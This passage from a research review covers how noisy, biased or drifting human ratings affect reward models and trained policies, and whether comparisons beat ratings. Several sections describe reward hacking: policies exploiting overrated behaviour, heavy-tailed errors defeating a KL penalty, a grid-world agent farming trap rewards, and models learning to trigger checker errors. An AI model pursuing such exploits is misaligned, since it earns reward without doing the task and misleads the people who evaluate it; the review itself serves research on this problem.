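Metz and colleagues' simulated ratings make the split harder because they discount later rewards, while the loss adds up predicted rewards without discounting. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the last of fifty steps counts 61% as much towards the rating as the first. In the driving tasks, with a discount factor of 0.8, the first ten steps of a fifty-step segment carry 89% of the weight, but the loss counts all fifty equally. Segments start at random points, so the same kind of step is sometimes early and sometimes late, and the mismatch probably acts more like extra noise than a consistent bias.

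### Learned and true reward in simulated robots

Metz and colleagues tested how robust reward models are to noise. For each task, they generated five datasets of 10,000 segments. They trained reward models on six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description assigns a number to a cluster of similar steps, and a descriptive preference compares two clusters. The researchers then correlated each learned reward with the true reward on separate data.

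In the simulated robot tasks, most kinds of feedback without noise produced rewards that correlated strongly with the true reward. Corrections and demonstrations did worse because they come from an expert program's behaviour, which reflects the reward formula only indirectly.

In both HalfCheetah (a running robot) and Walker2d, the correlation generally fell as noise increased. It fell most for rewards learned from ratings and comparisons. It was more stable for rewards learned from descriptions, and for those learned from demonstrations it started lower but changed less. Metz and colleagues saw similar effects in their other tasks.

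This doesn't mean that people would describe behaviour more reliably than they rate it. A description gives a number to a single averaged step, so the model doesn't have to infer which of fifty steps earned it. The model learns from demonstrations by comparing them with random behaviour, and a moderately distorted demonstration is probably still much better than random behaviour. The same level of noise can therefore harm some kinds of feedback much more than others. Metz and colleagues also acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

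Ratings lose most of their information at high noise levels. At a noise level of 0.5, one extra point of true quality raises the average noisy rating by only about 0.24 points in the middle of the scale, while individual ratings scatter by about 2.5 points. A dataset of 10,000 ratings at this noise level provides about as much information about a slope as 100 ratings at a noise level of 0.1.

Noise of that size is well above the 0.11 to 0.15 estimated from Yu and colleagues' repeated clips. Correlation is also an incomplete measure because it ignores the scale and zero point of the learned reward. A high correlation did not reliably lead to a good policy.

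### Reward models for language-model answers

Two 2026 papers with the same lead author tested how label noise affects reward models trained on scores for single answers. In the first, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues used three public datasets: HelpSteer, where people score helpfulness from 0 to 4; UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 gives an overall score from 1 to 10; and PKU-SafeRLHF, which grades the severity of harm from 0 to 3. They converted the scores to high or low and flipped 20% of the training labels. They trained a small network on the output of a fixed language model and tested it on unchanged labels.

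*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same datasets but made the chance of a flip depend on the answer. The table gives results for ordinary training, with no correction for noise. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and a model that always predicted the average label would get 0.

| Dataset | *R*², same flip rate for all answers | *R*², flip rate depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
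| HelpSteer | 0.087 | −0.187 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.652 |

On HelpSteer, noise that varied from answer to answer left the reward model worse than a constant guess. Correcting for a single average flip rate raised its *R*² to 0.100, while estimating a rate for each answer raised it to 0.343, so the differences in flip rate between answers mattered on this dataset.

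Neither paper's main results include ordinary training without added noise, so the table doesn't show how much of the shortfall the noise caused. HelpSteer is difficult even with little noise. The optimal-transport paper's method, which leaves suspicious labels out of training, reached only 0.376 with 5% of labels flipped.

The low HelpSteer figures also overstate the damage to the ranking of answers. Pan and colleagues show that the expected training loss is a mixture of the loss on correct labels and the loss on wrong ones, and conclude that ordinary training inevitably memorises noise. But the mixture formula shows something milder. If an answer belongs to the high class with probability *p* and every label has a chance *ρ* of being wrong, the best prediction for the noisy labels is

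$$\rho+(1-2\rho)\,p$$

With *ρ* = 0.2, predictions for cases whose label is certain move from 0 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.8, but the order of the answers stays the same. The published errors imply that only about 10% of HelpSteer's test labels belong to the rarer class. Random flips raise that share to about 26% in training, which shifts the average prediction by 0.16. This shift lowers *R*² by at least 0.28, even if the model ranks every answer correctly.

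A larger language model helped only slightly. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of labels flipped, ordinary training reached an *R*² of 0.648 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.686 with the 72-billion-parameter one. The language model's weights stayed fixed, so this comparison can't show whether larger models memorise more when developers train all of them.

Both papers use datasets of numerical ratings but reduce each score to high or low, so their results are less informative about numerical ratings than the choice of datasets suggests. After this conversion, a 7 that should have been an 8 usually causes no error, while a score that crosses the cutoff causes the largest possible error. Real raters make many small errors, which these experiments leave out.

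The optimal-transport paper also estimates how much noise the datasets originally contained. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, which flags labels that look wrong given a model's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, two datasets of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that scores are cleaner than comparisons, because Cleanlab can't distinguish a wrong label from one that is hard to predict, and the winner of a comparison can be hard to predict when the two answers are almost equally good.

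*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a reward model for ordinal labels, which have an order but no fixed spacing, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, with different amounts of label noise. Without added noise, the model picked the better answer 84.3% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Accuracy fell gradually as more labels were made random, and was close to chance (53.2%) only when every label was random. In all the other noise conditions, accuracy on safety questions stayed between 74.3% and 89.5%, probably because the difference between a safe and an unsafe answer is often large enough for the model to learn despite many wrong labels.

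## What noisy ratings do to the trained policy

Random errors tend to cancel over time when an agent learns directly from ratings, because each rating has a new error. If the agent learns from a reward model instead, it gets the same error each time it repeats a behaviour, because the model's predictions don't change, and it can learn to prefer behaviour that the model overrates.

### Fresh errors average out

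Nguyen and colleagues used simulated ratings directly as rewards for their translation systems, with no reward model in between. They trained with a policy gradient method, in which the system produces a translation *y*, receives a rating *R(y)*, and adjusts its weights to make highly rated translations more likely. On average, the adjustment follows

$$\nabla J=E_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

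A random error *ε* in each rating adds the term *E*[*ε* ∇log *π(y)*] to the gradient of the average reward *J*. Here *π(y)* is the probability that the policy produces translation *y*, and ∇log *π(y)* is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. The added term is zero because the error averages to zero for every translation. Noisy ratings therefore push the policy in the right direction on average, although individual updates vary more.

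Suppose a robot arm chooses between movement A, which deserves a 7, and movement B, which deserves a 5, and currently picks each half the time. A single weight controls the choice. Most policy gradient methods first subtract a baseline, here the average rating of 6. With correct ratings, every trial then gives the same gradient of 0.5 towards A. If the ratings have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the gradient from a single trial has a standard deviation of 0.7 and pushes the policy towards B 24% of the time. The average gradient over 50 trials has a standard deviation of 0.1 and practically never pushes it towards B. Doubling the rating error quadruples the number of trials needed for the same precision.

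The baseline also removes a rater's constant harshness if all episodes have the same length, but it doesn't remove harshness that depends on the behaviour. A rater who takes three points off A but none off B reverses the gradient, and more trials then train the arm more reliably toward the worse behaviour. Errors near the ends of the scale cause a milder version of this problem because they don't average to zero.

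### Choosing the best of 100

A reward model can turn random rating errors into consistent ones. If it has learned to score a mediocre clip 9, it will give that clip a 9 every time.

Suppose the model scores 100 options whose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent and have the same distribution. With perfect scores, the top-scoring option would have a true quality of about 2.5 on average. With these errors, it has an average score of about 3.5 but an average true quality of only about 1.8, because picking the highest score favors large positive errors as well as high quality.

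With bell curves, the expected quality of an option with predicted score *m* is

$$E[q\mid m]=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

*σ_q* is the spread of quality and *σ_e* is the spread of the errors. When the two are equal, the fraction is one half. The table shows the effect of giving the agent more options.

| Number of options | Best true quality | Predicted quality of the model's choice | True quality of the model's choice |
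|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

Choosing from more candidates still helps here, but it widens the gap between the predicted and true scores. If a person repeatedly rated the candidate the reward model scored highest from a set of 100, with fresh errors each time, the ratings would average 1.8, while the reward model would give it 3.5 every time.

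Real training can go worse than the table suggests. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) compares chatbots trained on two reward models, one fitted to clean human preferences and the other to noisy ones. The noise was in comparisons rather than ratings, but it also reached the policy through a fixed reward model. A separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers in place of a human expert. The scores kept improving with the clean model but declined late in training with the noisy one. In a test of helpfulness, the chatbot trained on the clean model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the other.

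Independent bell-curve errors of constant size can't cause such a decline, because under such errors the true quality of the model's choice never falls as the number of options grows. One likely cause is that the errors grow as the policy moves away from the behaviour people judged. The chatbot trained on the noisy model did move further from its starting point. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high predicted reward without a high true one, also gets worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

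### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors can also cause a decline, even when they are rare, if their probability falls too slowly as their size grows. Under a bell curve, the probability falls extremely fast. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance of an error above *x* points is 1/*x*², for *x* of at least 1. Among 100 options, about one will have an error above 10, while the best true quality is only 2.5. The option the model scores highest is then usually the one with the largest error, and its true quality is close to the average of 0. Adding options makes this worse, because the largest error grows much faster than the best true quality.

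Developers often try to keep a policy close to the starting model by penalizing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. This divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, averaged over the trained policy's own answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high predicted reward but are no more useful than the starting model.

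A calculation with the same distribution shows why. Errors above 10,000 points occur in one answer in 100 million. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains at least 100 points of predicted reward on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.13, because 99% of its behaviour has hardly changed and the logarithm of a millionfold increase in probability is only about 14. If the errors followed a bell curve with a spread of 1, errors above 10,000 would be so improbable that the same change would produce a divergence of about 500,000, and the penalty would prevent the policy from changing that far.

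By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, the best policy under the penalty becomes arbitrarily useful as developers loosen it. They also searched for extreme outputs of existing reward models and found tails that looked light, though they warn that future sources of reward may have heavy tails.

A person who rates from 0 to 10 can't be wrong by more than 10 points, so larger errors must come from the reward model, for instance when it extends a trend in the ratings to behaviour that nobody rated.

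### A positive scale can pay the agent to stall

A constant error in the ratings matters when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts, even though adding two points to every rating changes neither their order nor the differences between them.

Suppose a rater scores every movement of the robot arm from 1 to 10, and the episode ends when the arm presses the button. Pressing it earns a 10, and hovering just above it earns a 5. An arm that presses immediately gets a return of 10, while one that hovers for fifty movements gets 250. Discounting helps little, because hovering forever is still worth 500 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 25 with a factor of 0.8. If the experimenter subtracts 6 from every rating, each movement spent hovering scores -1 and pressing scores 4, so the arm presses immediately.

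Subtracting too much creates the opposite problem. If a walking robot loses a point at every time step, whatever it does, and a fall ends the episode, it can stop the losses by falling over.

Ramesh and colleagues cite later work by Knox and Stone, who noticed that human trainers tend to give positive rewards, which creates unwanted feedback loops. TAMER avoids this problem because its agent considers only the signal for its next action. A reward model fitted to ratings from 1 to 10 does not avoid it unless the experimenter shifts the scale. If the model spreads a rating over fifty steps, even the worst possible segment gets an average reward of 0.02 per step.

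A grid-world experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) shows how strong this incentive can be. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and 4 points each time it entered a "trap" that the designer wanted it to avoid. On the largest grid, an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm entered traps about 43 times per episode at the end of training and collected an average reward of 166. Trap visits account for nearly all of that reward, so the agent had apparently learned to go in and out of traps instead of finishing. The error here was in the designer's reward, but a human rater who scored the trap at 4 every time would create the same incentive.

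### Translation systems that survived most distortions

Nguyen and colleagues first trained their systems on human translations of TED talks. The systems then translated about 165,000 sentences in each language pair and received one simulated rating for each. With undistorted ratings, the average sentence score for German to English rose by 2.82 points from 38.26, and the score for Chinese to English rose by 1.08 points from 32.79. They repeated each experiment five times and measured how much of this gain remained when the ratings were distorted.

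| Distortion of the ratings | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|
| Random error with 20% of the human variance | None |
| Random error with 100% of the human variance | About 30% |
| Rounding to six or more levels | None |
| Most settings for harshness or generosity | 10% or less |
| Extreme harshness (a power of 4) | Up to 35% |
| Extreme generosity (a power of 0.25) | 0% to 7% |

The systems improved even when the random error was larger than in the human data, and when ratings were rounded to 0 or 1. Extremely harsh ratings did more damage than extremely generous ones because they gave most translations almost the same score. Nguyen and colleagues write in their introduction that realistic noise does not significantly reduce performance, which is hard to reconcile with a 30% loss when the variance matched that of human ratings.

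If fresh errors leave the gradient correct on average, the loss must come mainly from the limited number of ratings. The German system made about 2,600 updates, each based on 64 translations. At a score of 38, one rating has a spread of about 24 points, so the average of 64 ratings is typically off by about 3, about as much as the system gained over the whole run. More training might recover some of the loss. Without noise, five passes over the German sentences raised the gain from 2.82 to 6.73, but the noise experiments used a single pass.

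The choice of algorithm also mattered. Nguyen and colleagues first tried one that estimates the value of every possible next word, but couldn't get reasonable results. They attribute this to estimates that are often too high for words the system rarely chooses. An estimate that is too high can mislead the system, as an error in a reward model can, until the system has tried the word often enough to correct the estimate. The algorithm they settled on estimates only how good a partial translation is on average.

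The main results are slightly inflated because over 95% of the sentences had already appeared in the first stage of training. On new sentences, the gains without noise were 1.82 and 0.86 points on a related measure. As in the main results, the systems were robust to most distortions but not to very coarse, very harsh or very noisy ratings.

### Rewards that shrink as the agent improves

After their trials with human raters, Ramesh and colleagues simulated a trainer whose standards rise. They multiplied the rewards in four Atari games by a factor that started at 1 and fell as the agent's best score rose. The factor fell linearly or exponentially, and it changed once halfway through training, every two million steps, or at every new high score. The agents trained for ten million steps, and the table gives their average true score over the last million.

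| When and how the factor fell | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders | Beam Rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never (no drift) | 15.4 | 24.2 | 83.1 | 489.4 |
| Once, halfway, linear | 16.0 | 40.9 | 99.8 | 988.5 |
| Once, halfway, exponential | 4.1 | 0.4 | 57.2 | 121.9 |
| Every 2 million steps, linear | 6.9 | 9.3 | 104.1 | 1107.0 |
| Every 2 million steps, exponential | 3.8 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 140.4 |
| Every high score, linear | −20.3 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 527.5 |
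| Every high score, exponential | −6.8 | 0.3 | 43.8 | 239.7 |

In the worst cases, the Breakout score fell by more than 98%, and the Pong agent ended up losing almost every point, which put it near the lowest possible score of −21.

The published results only partly support Ramesh and colleagues' conclusion that training suffers more when the trainer's standards change more often or more sharply. Agents trained with a single linear change halfway through scored higher than agents trained without drift in all four games, and twice as high in Beam Rider. When the factor changed at every high score, the sharper exponential change did less damage than the linear one in Pong and Space Invaders. The published averages have no error margins, and gains this large from a distorted reward suggest that scores may vary a great deal from run to run.

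In games without negative rewards, the factor multiplies all rewards at a given moment by the same number, which doesn't change which policy is best. The damage probably comes from changes in the factor over time. The agents used an actor-critic algorithm, in which a critic predicts the return and an actor makes actions more likely if they beat the prediction. If the critic has learned to predict 10 points and the trainer now gives 5 for the same play, all the agent's actions fall short of the prediction, and training pushes the agent away from what it had learned. The critic can adjust after one change, but frequent changes keep its predictions out of date. Rewards that fall exponentially can also get so close to zero that the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

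Pong also has penalties, and the simulated trainer made these harsher as it gave less praise. This changed the balance between winning and losing points as well as the scale of the rewards.

The 98% figure is therefore a warning about unstable rewards, not an estimate of how much ordinary contrast effects would harm training. People in the trials shifted their ratings moderately in response to the previous video, whereas the simulated trainer's standards only ever rise, even if the agent gets worse again.

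### Why an accurate reward doesn't guarantee a good policy

Metz and colleagues trained policies on reward models fitted to each of six types of feedback, with five random seeds per setting. Even without noise, the results depended heavily on the task. In three environments, some types of feedback produced policies as good as the expert programs. In Swimmer and Ant, two other simulated robots, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

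The correlation between learned and true reward predicted these results only weakly. In Ant, a learned reward correlated strongly with the true one but led to a poor policy. In Humanoid, a simulated human body, policies came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated less with the true reward than in the other robot tasks.

The researchers measured the correlation on behaviour from agents they had already trained, and a new policy can behave in ways those agents didn't. A reward model might also rate 99% of the agents' behaviour accurately and overrate the other 1%. That error hardly affects the correlation, but the new policy can learn to produce the overrated behaviour all the time.

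The correlation also doesn't depend on the reward's zero point. The standard version of Humanoid gives 5 points for every step the robot stays upright, or 5,000 points over a full episode, and a fall ends the episode. A learned reward that is positive at every step would teach the robot to stay up, even if the reward distinguishes poorly between steps. So the kind of offset that makes a robot arm hover can help a robot whose task is to keep going. This might explain part of the Humanoid result, though Metz and colleagues don't test it.

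*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a third reason. It proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can train a worse policy than a less accurate one. Policy gradient methods depend on differences in reward between the answers a policy actually gives. If the robot arm's two movements had rewards of 6.01 and 5.99 instead of 7 and 5, the ranking would be the same, but the gradient would fall from 0.5 to 0.005. Multiplying all rewards by 100 would restore the gradient's size but also multiply the noise in its estimate. When a program instead generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

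Noisy ratings can hurt training in this way even when they don't change the order of the predictions. For example, at a noise level of 0.5 in Metz and colleagues' scheme, a reward model that learned the average ratings perfectly would give a policy only about a quarter of the original gradient in the middle of the scale.

Metz and colleagues found that policies trained on HalfCheetah were fairly sensitive to noise, except with descriptive feedback. But moderate noise sometimes improved the policy while making the reward model worse, particularly with corrections. They suggest that the noise acts like label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too confident. A correction marks one piece of behaviour as better than another. Noise mostly scrambles the order of nearly equal pairs, so the model may rely more on pairs with a clear difference. This explanation fits corrections and comparisons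 better than ratings, which don't require a choice between nearly equal behaviours. With five seeds, some of the improvements could also be due to chance.

### A grid world and fallible experts

Elahi and colleagues tested how noisy ratings affect a system that keeps collecting ratings while it learns. Their agent collected coins on a grid for 6,000 episodes, and they averaged the results over 20 runs. After each round of policy training, the agent played an episode, received a score and updated its reward estimate. When the researchers replaced some scores with random ones, the policy took longer to converge, and more noise slowed it further.

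Random scores of this kind don't change which policy is best, and the agent keeps getting new scores for its current behaviour. If an early score makes a bad route look good, the agent will try that route and receive lower scores for it. Metz and colleagues trained their reward models only once, so new scores don't correct the models' errors in this way.

In some experiments, less accurate feedback went with better results. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (Seraj, Meng and Sylvain, 2025) studied systems that receive a description of an item, pick a label for it, and learn only whether that label was correct. When a system's uncertainty was high, it could query a simulated expert who was right 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The expert either recommended a label or penalized the system for picking a label it didn't recommend. Neither kind of feedback was a rating. The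 table gives the regret (reward lost compared with the best policy, so lower is better) for one learning algorithm, PPO.

| Dataset and feedback | 20% accurate | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delicious, recommendation | 111.4 | 134.2 | 175.2 | 136.8 |
| Delicious, penalty | 101.4 | 119.3 | 127.1 | 139.9 |
| Bibtex, recommendation | 122.8 | 121.2 | 120.9 | 121.8 |
| Bibtex, penalty | 121.0 | 115.8 | 121.5 | 121.5 |

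On Delicious, the least accurate expert gave the best results with both kinds of feedback. On Bibtex, most differences were smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 5 to 8 points. Seraj and colleagues suggest that a poor expert's random advice makes the system try more labels, while a good expert's advice stops it from exploring. Their theoretical limit on regret improves as the expert becomes more accurate, but it covers the worst case, so actual results can follow a different order.

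The systems in this experiment always received the correct reward for the label they picked, as well as the expert's feedback. Bad advice could lead them to pick wrong labels in some rounds, but they could still learn from the reward which labels were right. An agent whose only reward is a noisy rating has nothing to check it against, so these results are no reason to prefer inaccurate raters.

### Noisy rewards for language models

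*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) contains the closest test of noisy numerical ratings in language-model training. The experiment added bell-curve noise to the numerical rewards during training, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 judged how often the trained model beat the starting model. Performance fell as the noise grew, but stayed relatively stable at moderate levels.

Other recent work deals with automatic checkers. A program compares a language model's answer to a maths problem, for example, with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. No human rates anything, but the mathematics of random errors is similar. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) uses two error rates, *ρ*⁺ for wrong answers that the checker accepts and *ρ*⁻ for correct answers that it rejects. If *r*\* is the correct reward, the average reward the model receives is

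$$E[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for all answers, so subtracting the average reward of a group of answers removes it. The errors then only multiply the training signal by 1 − *ρ*⁺ − *ρ*⁻. If the checker wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, the signal falls to 70% of full strength. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, training makes the model worse.

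*VIMPO* (2026) reports a test in which 25% of the rewards were flipped at random. This halves the signal, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes roughly four times as many answers. Both training methods tested did worse than with clean rewards, but the paper's own method kept an advantage over the other on every benchmark.

Real checkers also make systematic errors. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges tend to accept wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers often reject correct answers because of their format. Unlike random errors, these follow a pattern, so training can teach a policy to trigger or avoid them, as *Checking the Checkers* points out.

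Some of what a model learns from rating errors is harmless. If a checker rejects "1/2" because its answer key has "0.5", the model can learn to write decimals. But a judge that accepts any solution ending with a confident summary can teach the model to write such summaries instead of solving the problem. A low overall error rate gives little protection, because an error that affects one answer in a thousand at the start of training may affect most answers once the model learns to cause it.

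Human raters can have exploitable habits too. A rater who gives an extra two points to long answers, or to a robot that moves smoothly, teaches the policy to be long-winded or to move smoothly. That bonus affects the policy gradient in the same way as a reward for quality.

### Why the results differ

The percentages in these studies have different baselines. The 30% loss in the translation experiments is a share of the improvement from training, and equals about 2% of the final German score. Ramesh and colleagues' 98% is a share of the agent's whole score. Nguyen and colleagues also started with a competent translator that could lose little by learning slowly, while the Atari agents had to learn everything from the distorted rewards.

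The errors also differ in how long they last. The translation systems and the grid-world agent received new errors with new ratings, and the noise mainly slowed their learning. The chatbot trained on noisy comparisons could exploit the same mistakes throughout training, and its answers eventually got worse. The Atari agents had no random rating errors, but their reward scale kept changing.

The studies use different tasks and algorithms, so it is hard to say how much each of these factors contributes. A direct test would train two agents on the same task with errors of the same size. One agent would receive a newly drawn error each time it repeated a behaviour, while the other would receive the same error every time it repeated that behaviour. None of these studies makes that comparison. They also all use simulated or artificially added errors, so they don't show how much the mixture of random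 error, drift and personal standards in real people's ratings would harm a policy.

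## Whether comparisons are a better signal than ratings

A rater who scores everything two points too low still picks the better of two clips, and so does one whose standards have risen since last week. Comparisons therefore remove some of the errors that do the most damage in training. But they also discard information, and raters make other mistakes when they compare. Studies in several fields have tested both formats, with mixed results.

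### What a comparison cancels

When a rater compares two clips, their usual harshness or a bad mood affects both clips equally, so it cancels out. The rater also doesn't need a fixed scale. Someone who scores most clips between 6 and 8 and someone who uses every number will give the same answer as long as they agree on which clip is better.

In the earlier example with four segments, a generous rater scored the two poor ones (A and B) and a harsh rater scored the two good ones (C and D), so a linear reward model ranked the segments in the wrong order. If each rater had compared their two segments instead, the generous rater would have preferred B to A, and the harsh rater D to C. The same linear model would then have learned that reward rises with quality, and ranked all four correctly.

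A more flexible model might still get the order wrong, because nobody compared a poor segment with a good one. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) shows that accuracy depends on which pairs people compare. If people compare every pair of *d* items equally often, the upper limit on the total squared error grows with *d*². If the items form two groups linked by only one pair, it grows with *d*³. A project that mostly compares segments from the same stage of training would have this problem.

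Comparisons can also have systematic errors. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators who compared pairs of chatbot answers preferred the second in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. People may favour the answer they read last, or the second answer may more often have come from a stronger model.

### A proof that depends on its assumptions

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, tried to explain mathematically why comparisons have been so successful. In a contextual bandit, the system sees a situation, picks one action and receives one reward, and its choice has no later consequences. Ji and colleagues model a rating as

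$$\tilde r=h(r,\varepsilon),\qquad \bar h(r)=E_\varepsilon[h(r,\varepsilon)]$$

Here *r* is the true reward, *ε* is a random number from a bell curve, and *h* is the rater's way of turning both into a rating. The average rating for a given true reward is *h̄(r)*. The model makes three assumptions:

- Average ratings always rise with the true reward, so the rater gets the order right on average.
- Errors are as likely to be positive as negative, but they can grow with the reward and have much longer tails than a bell curve.
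- The rater doesn't distort the scale too abruptly.

In Ji and colleagues' main example, rewards run from 0 to 1, and an item with reward *r* gets an average rating of *r*². This describes a harsh rater, like the one Nguyen and colleagues simulated, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never raises it. A reward of 0.3 becomes an average rating of 0.09, and 0.9 becomes 0.81. The example therefore doesn't fit Ji and colleagues' description of a rater with strong opinions, who marks poor items down and good items up.

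The algorithm they analyse averages the ratings for each action and subtracts a penalty, which is larger for actions with few ratings. They prove that if some actions have very few ratings, the algorithm can keep choosing a bad action however large the dataset, because one of those ratings may be so high that the penalty doesn't make up for it. This requires errors of unlimited size, which people can't make on a scale from 0 to 10. A penalty based on the width of the scale would prevent the failure.

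A distorted scale can slow learning even when every action has plenty of ratings. On the squared scale, true rewards of 0 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0 and 0.01, so poor options are hard to tell apart. In the worst case, the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks no faster than 1/*n*^(1/4) with *n* ratings. With *n* comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor. At these rates, halving the gap would take about 4 times as many comparisons, but 16 times as many ratings.

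However, the guarantee for comparisons includes a very large constant. With rewards up to 1 and 100 combinations of situation and action, one factor in that constant is about 22,000. Comparisons may do much better than the guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that they work better than ratings with datasets of realistic size.

The proof also assumes that ratings are biased and comparisons are not. Ji and colleagues then applied the same bias to both formats in a problem with one situation and two actions. The numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action satisfied

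$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2$$

Here *σ*² measures the size of the rating errors. If all ratings lie between 0 and 1, it is at most 0.25, so the project would need less than a sixteenth as many ratings as comparisons. This result is biased against comparisons, because under the Bradley-Terry model people would pick the worse option 27% of the time even when the rewards differ by 1, the largest possible difference.

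Ji and colleagues infer that real comparisons are less biased than ratings, since comparisons have done better in practice. The strength of that inference depends on how strong the practical evidence is.

### Crowdworkers who compared or scored

Scores can be turned into an order, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that they contain at least as much information as comparisons only if people make the same kind of errors in both formats.

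Shah and colleagues tested this in seven experiments with 100 crowdworkers each. They randomly assigned each worker either to give numerical answers or to compare pairs of items. They turned the numerical answers into an order and counted the mistakes, counting a tie as half a mistake. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answers, the table shows how often workers disagreed with one another.

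| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
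| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Workers who compared items made fewer errors in every task than workers who scored them. If people compared two items by privately scoring each one with independent errors, the error rates would have been equal. The difference was largest for distances, where the scores put pairs in the right order only slightly more often than chance. Many people know that Boston is closer to New York than to Los Angeles but couldn't give either distance in miles.

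The two tasks closest to rating an agent's behaviour, taglines and search results, showed smaller differences, of two and five points. The times are also hard to interpret, because they cover the whole task and a set of items may require fewer comparisons than scores. If the ten photographs formed five pairs, each comparison took about 6 seconds and each age estimate about 7.

Workers who compare items may order them better without giving better estimates of their values. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated the values from five randomly chosen workers per format, and repeated this 100 times. The average squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores, while for spelling mistakes scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358). Before measuring the errors, they rescaled each set of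 estimates to run from −1 to 1, like the true values. This gave the comparisons a scale they don't provide by themselves.

They also proved that, with enough data, the best achievable error depends on the number of items and judgements in the same way for both formats. Which format is better therefore depends on how noisy each is, and collecting more data doesn't change that. But their upper and lower limits on the error for comparisons are at least 400,000 times apart, so the proof doesn't show how much less noisy comparisons have to be to beat ratings.

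### Rating one video or comparing two

White, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for ratings in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* because a comparison provides at most one bit of information and gives people no way to say that both clips are bad. An agent trained on comparisons may therefore settle on poor behaviour that beats the alternatives people have seen.

In one study, 20 people trained simulated robots on one of three tasks: running, swimming or doing a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and another 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order. The average participant gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took about 60% longer. Participants generally found comparisons more demanding and frustrating, though they liked the two methods equally.

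Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons in the running task and better in the swimming task. In the backflip task, White and colleagues thought the best flip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted. But only six or seven people took part in each task. The researchers also report a clearer advantage for ratings among the three best participants in the running and swimming tasks, but this is weak evidence because they selected those people by their results.

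Participants rated clips only as good or bad, so each answer still carried at most one bit, and the study can't show that finer scales help. It does show that judging one clip can be quicker and less tiring than judging two. But each comparison covers two clips, so people who compared judged more clips per minute (17.4 against 14).

White and colleagues tested finer scales with one member of their team as the only rater. The rater trained the running robot three times with each number of levels from two to eight, and scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight. With simulated raters who made no errors, more levels helped a walking robot but harmed a four-legged one. White and colleagues suspect that evenly spaced boundaries between the levels suited the four-legged robot poorly. So the best number of levels depends on the task as well as on how finely people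 can judge.

### Translations rated and compared

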